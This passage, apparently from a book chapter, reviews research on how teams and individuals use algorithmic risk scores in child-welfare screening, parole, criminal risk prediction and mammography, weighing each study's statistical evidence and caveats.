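Most of the people described so far, such as bail judges and loan officers, make each decision alone. In Colorado, small teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and in some counties they see a risk score first. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in one of the state's largest counties. When teams could see the score, children seemed to suffer less harm afterwards, although the teams investigated no more families overall and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores.

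### A morning meeting

Suppose a teacher calls the county's hotline because a seven-year-old boy has a bruise and says he is afraid of his mother's new boyfriend. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five people, led by at least one supervisor, reviews the case. Someone reads the report aloud, then one member, usually the supervisor, looks up a risk score for each child named in it. Members also check criminal records, the family's history with child protection and other internal files, while a colleague types the main points into a shared document. They talk until they all agree on what to do.

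The team can send an investigator or close the case. If it closes the case, it can still offer voluntary services, send a family visitor or alert the police. If it does none of these, nobody contacts the family, who may never learn that someone reported them. Teams investigate about 30% of cases.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, though staff seem to discuss only the score. The screen shows the household's highest score most prominently. The model, which has an AUC of 0.76, relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. It uses nothing from the current report, so neither the bruise nor the boyfriend affects the boy's score.

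The county encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require them to. In training, staff learned that a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation even if the family has no history. They also learned that a long history doesn't justify an investigation if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

In one real case, three children had scores of 8, 2 and 1. The team noted that the family had already used a crisis centre, that there were no marks or bruises, and that the allegation did not meet the criteria for an investigation. The team closed the case and offered voluntary services.

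### The trial

Between November 2020 and March 2022, software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Staff opened the tool in both groups, but it showed no score for about half the households. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it, and they may have looked at it in others without noting it.

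Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. Doctors seldom record maltreatment explicitly, so the researchers counted six kinds of visit that are more common among maltreated children. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can lead to a medical check. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

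| Outcome | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury admissions | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Visits with a maltreatment code | 0.01 | −16% | 0.59 |
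| Assault or self-harm | 0.02 | −34% | 0.14 |

All six counts fell while total hospital visits hardly changed, which makes it less likely that families had simply become more reluctant to seek care. The index fell by about a ninth of the gap between children the agency placed in foster care during the trial and the other children.

### How firm is the result?

The result for the index is only just statistically significant (p < 0.05), and none of the six separate results is. For injury admissions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. The estimate has also changed between drafts. Grimon and Mills (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the fall in injuries at 29%. An earlier abstract gives that figure for the same number of children as the current version, so the difference probably comes from changes to the analysis rather than new cases.

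Researchers often register their plans in advance so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the best result. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers added most of the detail on hospital outcomes in September 2022. The trial had ended by then, but they had not yet received the records. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they did not register a combined index, and they report four other ways of combining the hospital counts, which give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but it stays close to the threshold for statistical significance.

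The most striking finding, also unplanned, was that the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell by 60% (p = 0.004), but only about 47 children in the whole trial were in that group. Two outcomes in the original plan, new reports about the same child and removals from home, showed no clear change. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

There were mistakes in the randomisation too. In the first months, a fault overwrote some households' assignments, and the researchers had to drop 238 children. The attempt to fix it caused another problem. If a report listed no mother, the software assigned each sibling separately and displayed the whole family's scores if any one child was assigned to the group with scores. Three such siblings had only a one-in-eight chance of ending up in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills correct for this by accounting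 for the number of siblings. The fix also moved 80 children from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under an extreme assumption about these children that works against the tool, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.04 (p = 0.10).

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool, carried out the study's randomisation and supplied the scores. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, but their study belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. The hospital records came from the state's hospital association, so the developers had no control over the main outcome.

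### Different families, not more investigations

In the admissions experiment described earlier, decisions correlated with the score even though changing the score had no detectable effect on them. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the chance of an investigation was about the same at every score, with or without the tool, yet the score seems to have changed which families the teams chose to investigate. Anyone who measured the score's influence by how often teams investigated high-scoring families would have concluded that the teams ignored the score.

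Researchers can check whether teams got better at choosing which children to investigate by measuring harm among the children they did not investigate. Suppose that ten of every 100 children will be injured unless someone steps in, and a team investigates 30. If seven of the other 70 are later injured, the team has done no better than chance. If a team with the score also investigates 30 and only five of the others are later injured, it must have investigated two more of the endangered children, because random assignment made the groups alike at the start.

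In the trial, when the team could see the score, the children whose cases it closed had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see the score, compared with 6% when it couldn't. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so they are unlikely to have looked harder at children who had one.

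These results point in the same direction, but they would imply that investigations are very effective. Only 30% of children were investigated. If only those children benefited from the better choices, an average fall of 0.05 across all children means an extra benefit of about 0.17 for each investigated child. That is more than a third of the gap between children placed in foster care and the rest. An investigation may well help a child in serious danger this much, but it is a lot to expect on average, and the true effect could easily be smaller than the estimate.

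The score may also have reduced racial differences in who was investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. The gap almost disappeared when teams had the tool. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The researchers' preregistered version of this analysis found no statistically significant change.

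### From family history to the present allegation

The score improved decisions even though teams did not investigate high-scoring families more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that this was because it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past. In the invented case, the boy's family might have a dozen earlier reports spread over nine years. Without a score, the team could spend much of its time working out how serious they were. With a score of 17, the team can quickly see that the history is serious and has more time to ask what has changed. It might discuss when the boyfriend moved in, whether the boy's sister is also at risk, and whether their father could take them.

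A high score also doesn't mean another visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. A team might reasonably prefer to visit a child with a lower score whose situation had suddenly worsened.

The meeting notes give this explanation some support. Grimon and Mills trained a language model to sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could predict if the team had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). The researchers also searched the notes for particular words. Siblings or custody came up in 59% of cases without the score and about 63% with it (p = 0.06). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 65% of cases without the score and about 69% with it (p = 0.04).

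These changes are small, and the list of time words includes terms for the family's past as well as its present, so a rise could mean that teams talked more about the family's history. In the registry, the researchers had said they were especially interested in whether staff paid more attention to the severity of the current allegation, for example through words suggesting an injury. The word searches they report measure other things, so the results are better used to suggest hypotheses than to test them.

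If the score helps by making a complicated file easier to handle, it should help most in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills measured complexity in three ways.

| Type of case | Share of children | Fall in harm index | Fall in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | 0.10 | None |
| Discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 27% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment | 16% | 0.31 | None |

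Almost all the benefit was in the complex cases, whichever measure of complexity was used. But the children in these cases were also in more danger, so there was more harm to prevent. The hospital measure is especially hard to interpret as complexity because teams couldn't see medical records and may have found some of those cases simple.

The score may also have helped only by reminding staff to think about the family's history, whatever number it showed. For about 11% of the children who should have had a score, staff looked for it but the system failed to display it. These children did no better than the comparison group, which suggests that opening the tool was not enough. But the group was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the main trial.

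### Would the score have done better alone?

No court or agency would let researchers leave these decisions to an algorithm. State law would not have allowed it either, because some allegations require an investigation whatever the score and others can't justify one. Grimon and Mills instead used the comparison group, in which teams had decided without the tool, to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

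| Team's decision | Score-only rule | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm recorded |
| Close | Close | The harm recorded |
| Investigate | Close | The harm recorded, assuming that closing the case would have done no damage |
| Close | Investigate | The harm recorded, minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

The assumption in the third row favours the rule, because under it the rule never harms a child by cancelling an investigation. For the last row, the researchers tried a range of benefits and assumed that each child would gain equally, except that harm could not fall below zero visits. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule unless the benefit of an investigation was implausibly large, at more than one standard deviation. The difference was not statistically significant.

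Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together probably outperformed the algorithm alone. Their comparison treated the algorithm-only rule favourably, which strengthens that conclusion, but the rule was a weak benchmark because it did not use what the caller had alleged. A model that used the allegation might have done better.

They also considered a milder rule, like the one in Allegheny County, under which the highest scores normally lead to an investigation. When teams worked without the tool, children with a score of 20 whose cases were closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. An automatic investigation might have protected some of them. When teams had the tool, the figure was about 0.1, so teams using their own judgement had already achieved most of the rule's possible benefit. This comparison involves few children, and the fall was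 not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

A score-only rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated on their own. There was no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm to these children more than teams did with the score.

### Should staff know something the score doesn't?

The county limited the information the model used, partly to remind staff that their own work still mattered and partly because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the scores. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still correctly explain that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk.

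This arrangement may avoid the mistake that radiologists made when they treated an AI's reading of an image as independent of their own. If the score already reflected the allegation, a team that also weighed the allegation would count it twice. A team that knows the score covers only history can weigh the allegation without this risk, but it could still count the history twice, because members look that up too.

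The drawback is that a model with less information usually predicts less well. FREOPP, an American think tank, notes that many predictive tools do use details of the current report. Grimon and Mills did not compare their tool with one of these, so they can't show that the narrower score led to better decisions. Their result fits the economic models described earlier, in which people work harder when their own findings can still change the decision, but their study did not test those models.

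### Mornings with the score, afternoons without it

A second study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), gives less reason for optimism. It examined a very similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool. In the county's sessions, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers have an hour to discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could see a score from 1 to 20 with a colour from green to red. Because of a limitation in the county's software, the score was available only in morning sessions.

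Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool had modest effects. Teams that used it investigated fewer of the lower-risk cases, and when they did act on one, they more often chose a less intrusive assessment over a formal investigation. In the analysis with the most controls, the chance that a team would take up a case fell by about nine percentage points with the tool if the risk was "low" or "medium", but hardly changed at higher levels. The county attached no recommendation to the colours, but cases just inside the red category were more likely to lead to a formal investigation than cases just below it. Most other colour changes made no difference.

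The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. Staff may have learned from the tool and begun to apply those lessons without it, or they may have looked at the score out of habit and stopped thinking about it. The model may also have become less accurate. We can't tell from the Colorado trial whether its effect would have lasted. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits for the first three-quarters of the children to enter the trial and none for the last quarter, but they had only a few months of hospital records for that quarter.

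The comparison between mornings and afternoons is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the tool arrived, morning teams took up 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Taken alone, those figures would suggest that the tool led to more investigations, not fewer. But the cases differed in other ways, including who had reported them. To separate the tool's effect from these differences, researchers would need to know how mornings and afternoons compared before it arrived. Haim and Vaithianathan describe such a comparison in their methods but acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. Their text is also inconsistent in places with their tables about what happened at each level of risk. The study is a useful warning that effects can fade, but its estimates of their size and direction are not reliable.

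### Was it the team?

Discussion may help, because a member who wants to follow or ignore a high score has to persuade everyone else in the room. Someone may also remember a fact about the family that the others have missed. Grimon and Mills observed meetings and thought colleagues encouraged one another to keep using the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a team is less likely than a lone worker to let the score determine the decision.

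Neither study tested how team discussion changes the use of a score, because in both counties a team discussed the cases with and without it. The Colorado trial therefore measures the effect of giving a score to a team. Grimon and Mills also compared teams of different sizes, most with four to six members. The tool seemed to reduce harm slightly more in larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger teams also seemed to do more to narrow some gaps between disadvantaged children and others. The county did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have differed in experience or in the cases they received.

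A trial in Northampton County suggests that a score can also help without a team discussion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted more often on high scores. But they were also making a different decision, so we can't tell whether the Colorado teams would have done the same if each member had worked alone.

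## Do boards and committees use scores better than individuals?

In the Colorado trial, a team decided every case, so the trial could not compare teams with individuals. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with small groups, all using the same risk tool. The groups followed the tool more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. A committee does better than its members mainly when they make different mistakes, and if they all see the same score first, they can end up making the same ones.

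### Five opinions or one?

Suppose each of a parole board's five members is right 70% of the time about whether a prisoner will reoffend, and their mistakes are independent. All five will be right 17% of the time, exactly four 36% of the time, and exactly three 31% of the time, so the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

If all five board members adopt a score that is also right 70% of the time, the board is right 70% of the time, no better than one member alone. The same is true if only three adopt it, because three votes are a majority.

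| Members who adopt the score | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None or one | 84% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three or more | 70% |

One member who adopts the score does no harm, because its mistakes replace hers and are still independent of the other members' mistakes. Two members who adopt it always make the same mistakes, and three form a majority, so the score decides the vote.

If the score is right 85% of the time, a five-member board that always follows it is right slightly more often than one whose members all ignore it. The board would be right 88% of the time if one member voted with the score and the other four kept using their own judgment.

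Real committees gain less accuracy from having several members than they would if members made mistakes independently. Members read the same file and often have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The gain also disappears if members are right less than half the time, because the majority is then wrong more often than any one of them.

### Groups that followed the tool more

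Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 American adults online. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, along with predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, of whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They then made their own predictions. Ninety-three people worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups that discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone agreed.

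| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was wrong | 53% | 68% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did (p < 0.001), but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Following COMPAS more often made little difference to accuracy because it was right in only 57% of the cases the researchers had prepared. If people had behaved the same way with a tool that was right 80% of the time, groups would have been right in 67% of cases and individuals in 60%. With a tool that was right 40% of the time, groups would have been right in 50% of cases and individuals in 53%.

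The task was also a poor test of pooled expertise. In a pilot, people who judged these cases without COMPAS were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A majority vote among three independent people with that accuracy would be right only 46% of the time.

In the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the tool's prediction and others used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed it so often. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The study's conditions may have encouraged this. Groups had to reach a consensus, and dropouts left nearly half of them with only two members by the end, too few for a majority when they disagreed.

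One advantage of groups was that they were more confident when they correctly overruled COMPAS, averaging 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.81 for individuals (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow COMPAS when every member has a weak opinion and reject it when one member has a strong opinion.

Groups also seemed fairer than individuals, though the two clearly differed on only one of seven fairness measures. On that measure, individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points (p = 0.028, not adjusted for the number of measures). Adherence was 60% in the 13 groups whose members had very different views of how race and the charge affect risk, compared with 75% in the other groups. These 13 groups were no more accurate than the others, but 13 is too few to support firm conclusions.

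### A chatbot that argues with the tool

Committees sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. The role can be uncomfortable, and colleagues may not take objections seriously if they know the speaker doesn't believe them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a chatbot in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

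The experiment involved 350 people in 120 groups. Each person privately predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, saw a risk tool's prediction, discussed the case with the group and could then change their answer. The majority's answer became the group's decision. Some groups had no chatbot. In the others, a chatbot argued against either the tool's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout.

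Of the four chatbot designs, only the one that argued against the tool throughout made groups significantly more accurate (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because tests of four useless designs would produce at least one such result almost a fifth of the time. The improvement also came mainly in cases like those in the tool's training data. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with few previous offences from that data, and the tool was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The chatbot did not reliably help groups notice these errors.

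Members of groups where the chatbot kept challenging the tool wrote about 200 more words than those in groups without the chatbot. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). A committee that chose its procedures based on its members' preferences might therefore reject the only design that seemed to work. A newer model might produce better arguments, since this one sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it. But a more persuasive chatbot could also persuade a group to reject a correct prediction.

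### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) studied forecasts he had helped develop for Pennsylvania's parole board. For each prisoner, the board received a forecast of arrest for a violent crime, arrest for another crime, or no arrest. The board also saw a rating of the forecast's reliability (low, medium or high), based on how consistently the algorithm reached the same answer.

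In the second half of 2012, staff could not prepare every forecast before the prisoner's hearing, so Berk compared cases where the forecast was ready with those where it came too late. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first hearing, the board paroled 58% with a forecast and 62% without one. Staff had prioritised forecasts for people in prison for violent crimes, so Berk also analysed that group separately. The table shows how often the board paroled people in prison for other crimes when the forecast was highly reliable.

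| Forecast | Forecast came too late | Board saw forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% |
| Arrest for another crime | 51% | 52% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release people whom the algorithm expected to stay out of trouble. It already had much of the same information, so a large part of its agreement with the forecasts was not due to their influence. The fall from 54% to 39% suggests some influence, but Berk does not report how many prisoners it involved. There was no similar fall among people in prison for violent crimes, whose rates were 40% and 41%.

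Berk argues that the forecasts changed which prisoners the board released. He modelled the decisions the board made with forecasts, then applied the model to 5,153 prisoners whose cases the board had decided without them. The model predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have refused parole to 17% of the people it released and granted it to 48% of those it refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, and they may not show that the forecasts had any influence. They imply that about 29% of decisions would have changed, but his models also misclassified about 30% of the board's actual decisions. We would expect roughly this many differences even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

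Rearrests seemed to fall after the board began receiving forecasts routinely. Berk's estimates imply that arrests for violent crime among people on parole fell from about 3.3% to 2.3%, and arrests for other crimes from about 31% to 27%. But Berk compared hearings before and after forecasts became routine, so other changes in prisons or parole supervision around then could have contributed. When he allowed for more complicated trends over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to exclude the possibility that the forecasts had no effect.

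The study does not report how board members discussed cases or voted, so it can't show whether they used the forecasts better than one official would have. A board's decisions also don't necessarily follow risk. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, a study of New York's parole board, argues that boards refuse parole to low-risk people who could safely be released.

### Do screening panels dismiss what only the AI saw?

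Breast screening comes closer to the five-member example because many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus panel may discuss whether to recall the woman for tests. In a programme without AI, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that one of the two readers had judged the mammogram normal in 23% of screen-detected cancers. On average, a single reader would have missed about one in nine of all the detected cancers.

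The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI as a third reader for 54,991 women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what the panels did with each kind of flag. The last column below combines the other two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Had cancer, among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
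| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels were about a third as likely to recall a woman flagged only by AI as one flagged only by a single radiologist. But the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar pattern for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of the first group and about 3% of the second.

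The figures don't show whether the panels dismissed too many of the AI's flags. The panels may have picked out the few that looked most worrying and correctly dismissed the rest. To tell, researchers need to know how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers planned to examine this after enough time had passed.

The table suggests that agreement between different kinds of reader is more informative than agreement between similar ones. Panels found 97 cancers per 1,000 mammograms flagged by the AI and one radiologist, compared with 14 per 1,000 flagged by two radiologists but not the AI. The AI may have been more accurate than the second radiologist, or it may have made fewer of the same mistakes as the first.

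Panels can also dismiss real warnings when no AI is involved. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* looked at women whose cancers were found between screening rounds in a Swiss programme. Panels had discussed 26.1% of these women at the previous screening, compared with about 10% of cases normally. Doctors had investigated 13.5% of the women further without finding cancer, so panels had discussed about one in eight of the women without sending them for further tests.

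Letting an algorithm make the panel's decision has risks too. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI score to women whom radiologists had recalled between 2011 and 2013. At the chosen threshold, the score would have prevented 30% of the false alarms, but the share of cancerous lesions detected would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%. In 2024, Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues reported in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compared well with individual radiologists but could not match screening systems with several readers. A score can be more accurate than every member of a group and still be less accurate than the group. In the five-member example, this would be true of a score that was right 75% of the time.

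### When the score decides how many people look

A hospital can also use a score to decide which cases need a second opinion. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, each mammogram's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly ruled out a 20% increase,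 as it was designed to do, but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same proportion of false alarms. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also cites earlier analyses of the trial, in which radiologists using AI had 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers. Its headline is too confident because it rests partly on differences that Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively, such as 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without.

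Finding more cancers raises the share that screening catches, even if some of them would never have made anyone ill. Finding such harmless cancers probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in early ones confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If the AI mistakenly gives a cancer a low score, the sorting sends the scan to only one radiologist, so the patient loses the second opinion just when the AI has failed. The results suggest that such losses did not outweigh the benefits overall.

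Evidence from routine practice is also encouraging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, with a similar recall rate. The study was not randomised, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

### When tumour boards agree with AI

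A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared the decisions of a tumour board in Bengaluru, India, with advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology on 638 breast cancers. The board's decisions matched Watson's advice in 93% of cases.

The researchers counted agreement generously. They recorded a match if the software had labelled the board's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". The board also reviewed the cases of disagreement again, without seeing the software's advice, because some treatments had become available since its original decision. The 93% includes cases that matched only after this review.

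The board made its decisions without the software, so the figure measures neither adherence nor influence. High agreement might mean that the software was good, or that its advice and the board's decisions were based on the same treatment guidelines. To measure influence, a hospital could ask members to record a plan before seeing the software's advice and another after discussing it. It would then need to compare patients' outcomes with those of patients whose boards didn't use the software, because a changed plan isn't necessarily a better one.

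### Private estimates before discussion

Structured deliberation is designed to keep members' first opinions independent while still letting them learn from one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts do not have to meet. Each sends a private estimate to a facilitator, often with reasons. The facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates privately. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the estimates stop changing much.

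The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion. Members study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss their evidence and reasons, but they don't have to agree. Each member then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates. This lets a junior member disagree with the chair in both rounds without having to say so openly.

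The weight a score gets in this process depends partly on when members see it. Suppose five members privately put a prisoner's risk at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 65%, an average of 30%, and the score puts it at 50%. If they see the score first and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 30%, 35%, 37.5%, 40% and 57.5%, an average of 40%. The score now has half the weight, although nobody chose to give it that much. The member whose own estimate was 65% may know something important, but at 57.5% she stands out less, so her colleagues are less likely to ask for her reasons.

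If the facilitator instead adds the score at the end as a sixth estimate, the average is 33%. A board could give the score more weight if it had been more accurate than the members in past cases. It could also reveal the score after the first private estimates, so that members can discuss why it differs from theirs. They may then notice facts that the formula omits, but they may also converge on the score.

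Existing experiments only partly test these choices. In the devil's advocate experiment, people in every group made private predictions before seeing the tool's, much as they would under IDEA, so the experiment can't show whether that order helped. Natali (2026) examines the order more directly by distinguishing groups that deliberate before receiving AI advice from groups that receive it first.

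In *Competent but Rigid* (2023), two teachers and an AI worked as a committee to score and rank three student essays. They used the nominal group technique, which is meant to give every member an equal say. In Chiang and colleagues' summary of the result, people still treated the AI as a secondary member because it could take only a limited part in the group's discussion.

### Is the committee deliberating or ratifying?

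A committee deliberates if its members form their own views and the discussion can change the outcome. It ratifies if it mostly approves a decision that a score indicates or a staff member has already proposed. Both kinds can produce the same minutes and adherence rate. The ScreenTrustCAD panels recalled only about a quarter of the women they discussed, so they weren't approving every flag.

Recording members' private votes before discussion would help to show whether a committee is deliberating or just ratifying the score. Suppose a board's members initially disagree in 30 of 100 cases, and its final decision matches the score in all 30. The members are then settling every disagreement by following the score, whatever the arguments. If the final decisions sometimes go against both the score and the initial majority, members are probably persuading one another. Time per case is a cruder sign.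 A five-person board that hears 60 cases in a six-hour day has six minutes for each, which leaves little time for members to explain their reasons.

If five board members each spend 15 minutes on a case, it takes an hour more staff time than if one person spends 15 minutes on it. In the five-member example, the board makes 14 more correct decisions per 100 cases when its members judge independently, so each extra correct decision takes about seven hours of staff time. If every member adopts the score, the board takes just as long and makes no extra correct decisions. Giving only some cases a second reader, as in MASAI, could take less staff time.

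Committees can also weaken each member's sense of responsibility. In the 2023 experiment, participants divided credit for correct predictions and blame for wrong ones. Relative to an equal share, group members gave COMPAS somewhat more credit than individuals did, but not more blame. However, an equal share was a half for someone working alone with COMPAS and only a third for someone in a group.

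Sharing responsibility can discourage board members from reading the file. In the earlier example, reading the file reduced the judge's expected loss by 0.5 and the time it took counted as a loss of 0.3, so it was worth doing. If five board members share the expected loss equally, reading reduces each one's loss by only 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 lost in time. No member then has enough reason to read the file, even though the board would benefit if one did. A board can avoid this by making a named member responsible for reading each file and presenting it to the others, but any mistakes in her summary will then affect everyone who relies on it.

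## Which decision procedures reduce blind agreement and mistaken overrides?

An institution can also change how one person works with a risk score. It can require her to commit to an answer before she sees the score, explain the score to her, limit how far she may depart from it, or decide the easy cases without her. Several of these procedures reduce either blind agreement or mistaken overrides but increase the other.

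### Do people with an algorithm beat the algorithm?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together, nearly always with the person making the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

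People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Across all the experiments, people with an AI beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is discouraging for risk scores, because institutions usually adopt a score believing it predicts better than their staff.

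Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The results from the 420 papers were similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also left out simple predictive models, which include most risk scores used in courts, so the older analysis is the better guide for a judge or a caseworker.

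Average performance is also a narrow standard. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, a recidivism score improved lay people's predictions, but they remained less accurate than the score alone. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises three tests that Green and Chen proposed. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should judge its accuracy and their own correctly, and rely on it accordingly. They should not use it in ways that are biased by race or gender. Better average performance satisfies only the first test. Lee and colleagues cite later laboratory work by Green and Chen in which seeing a risk assessment changed how much people cared about risk compared with other considerations. A judge could therefore make worse decisions even if her predictions improved, for example by detaining a man she would previously have released so that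 he could keep his job.

### Deciding before seeing the score

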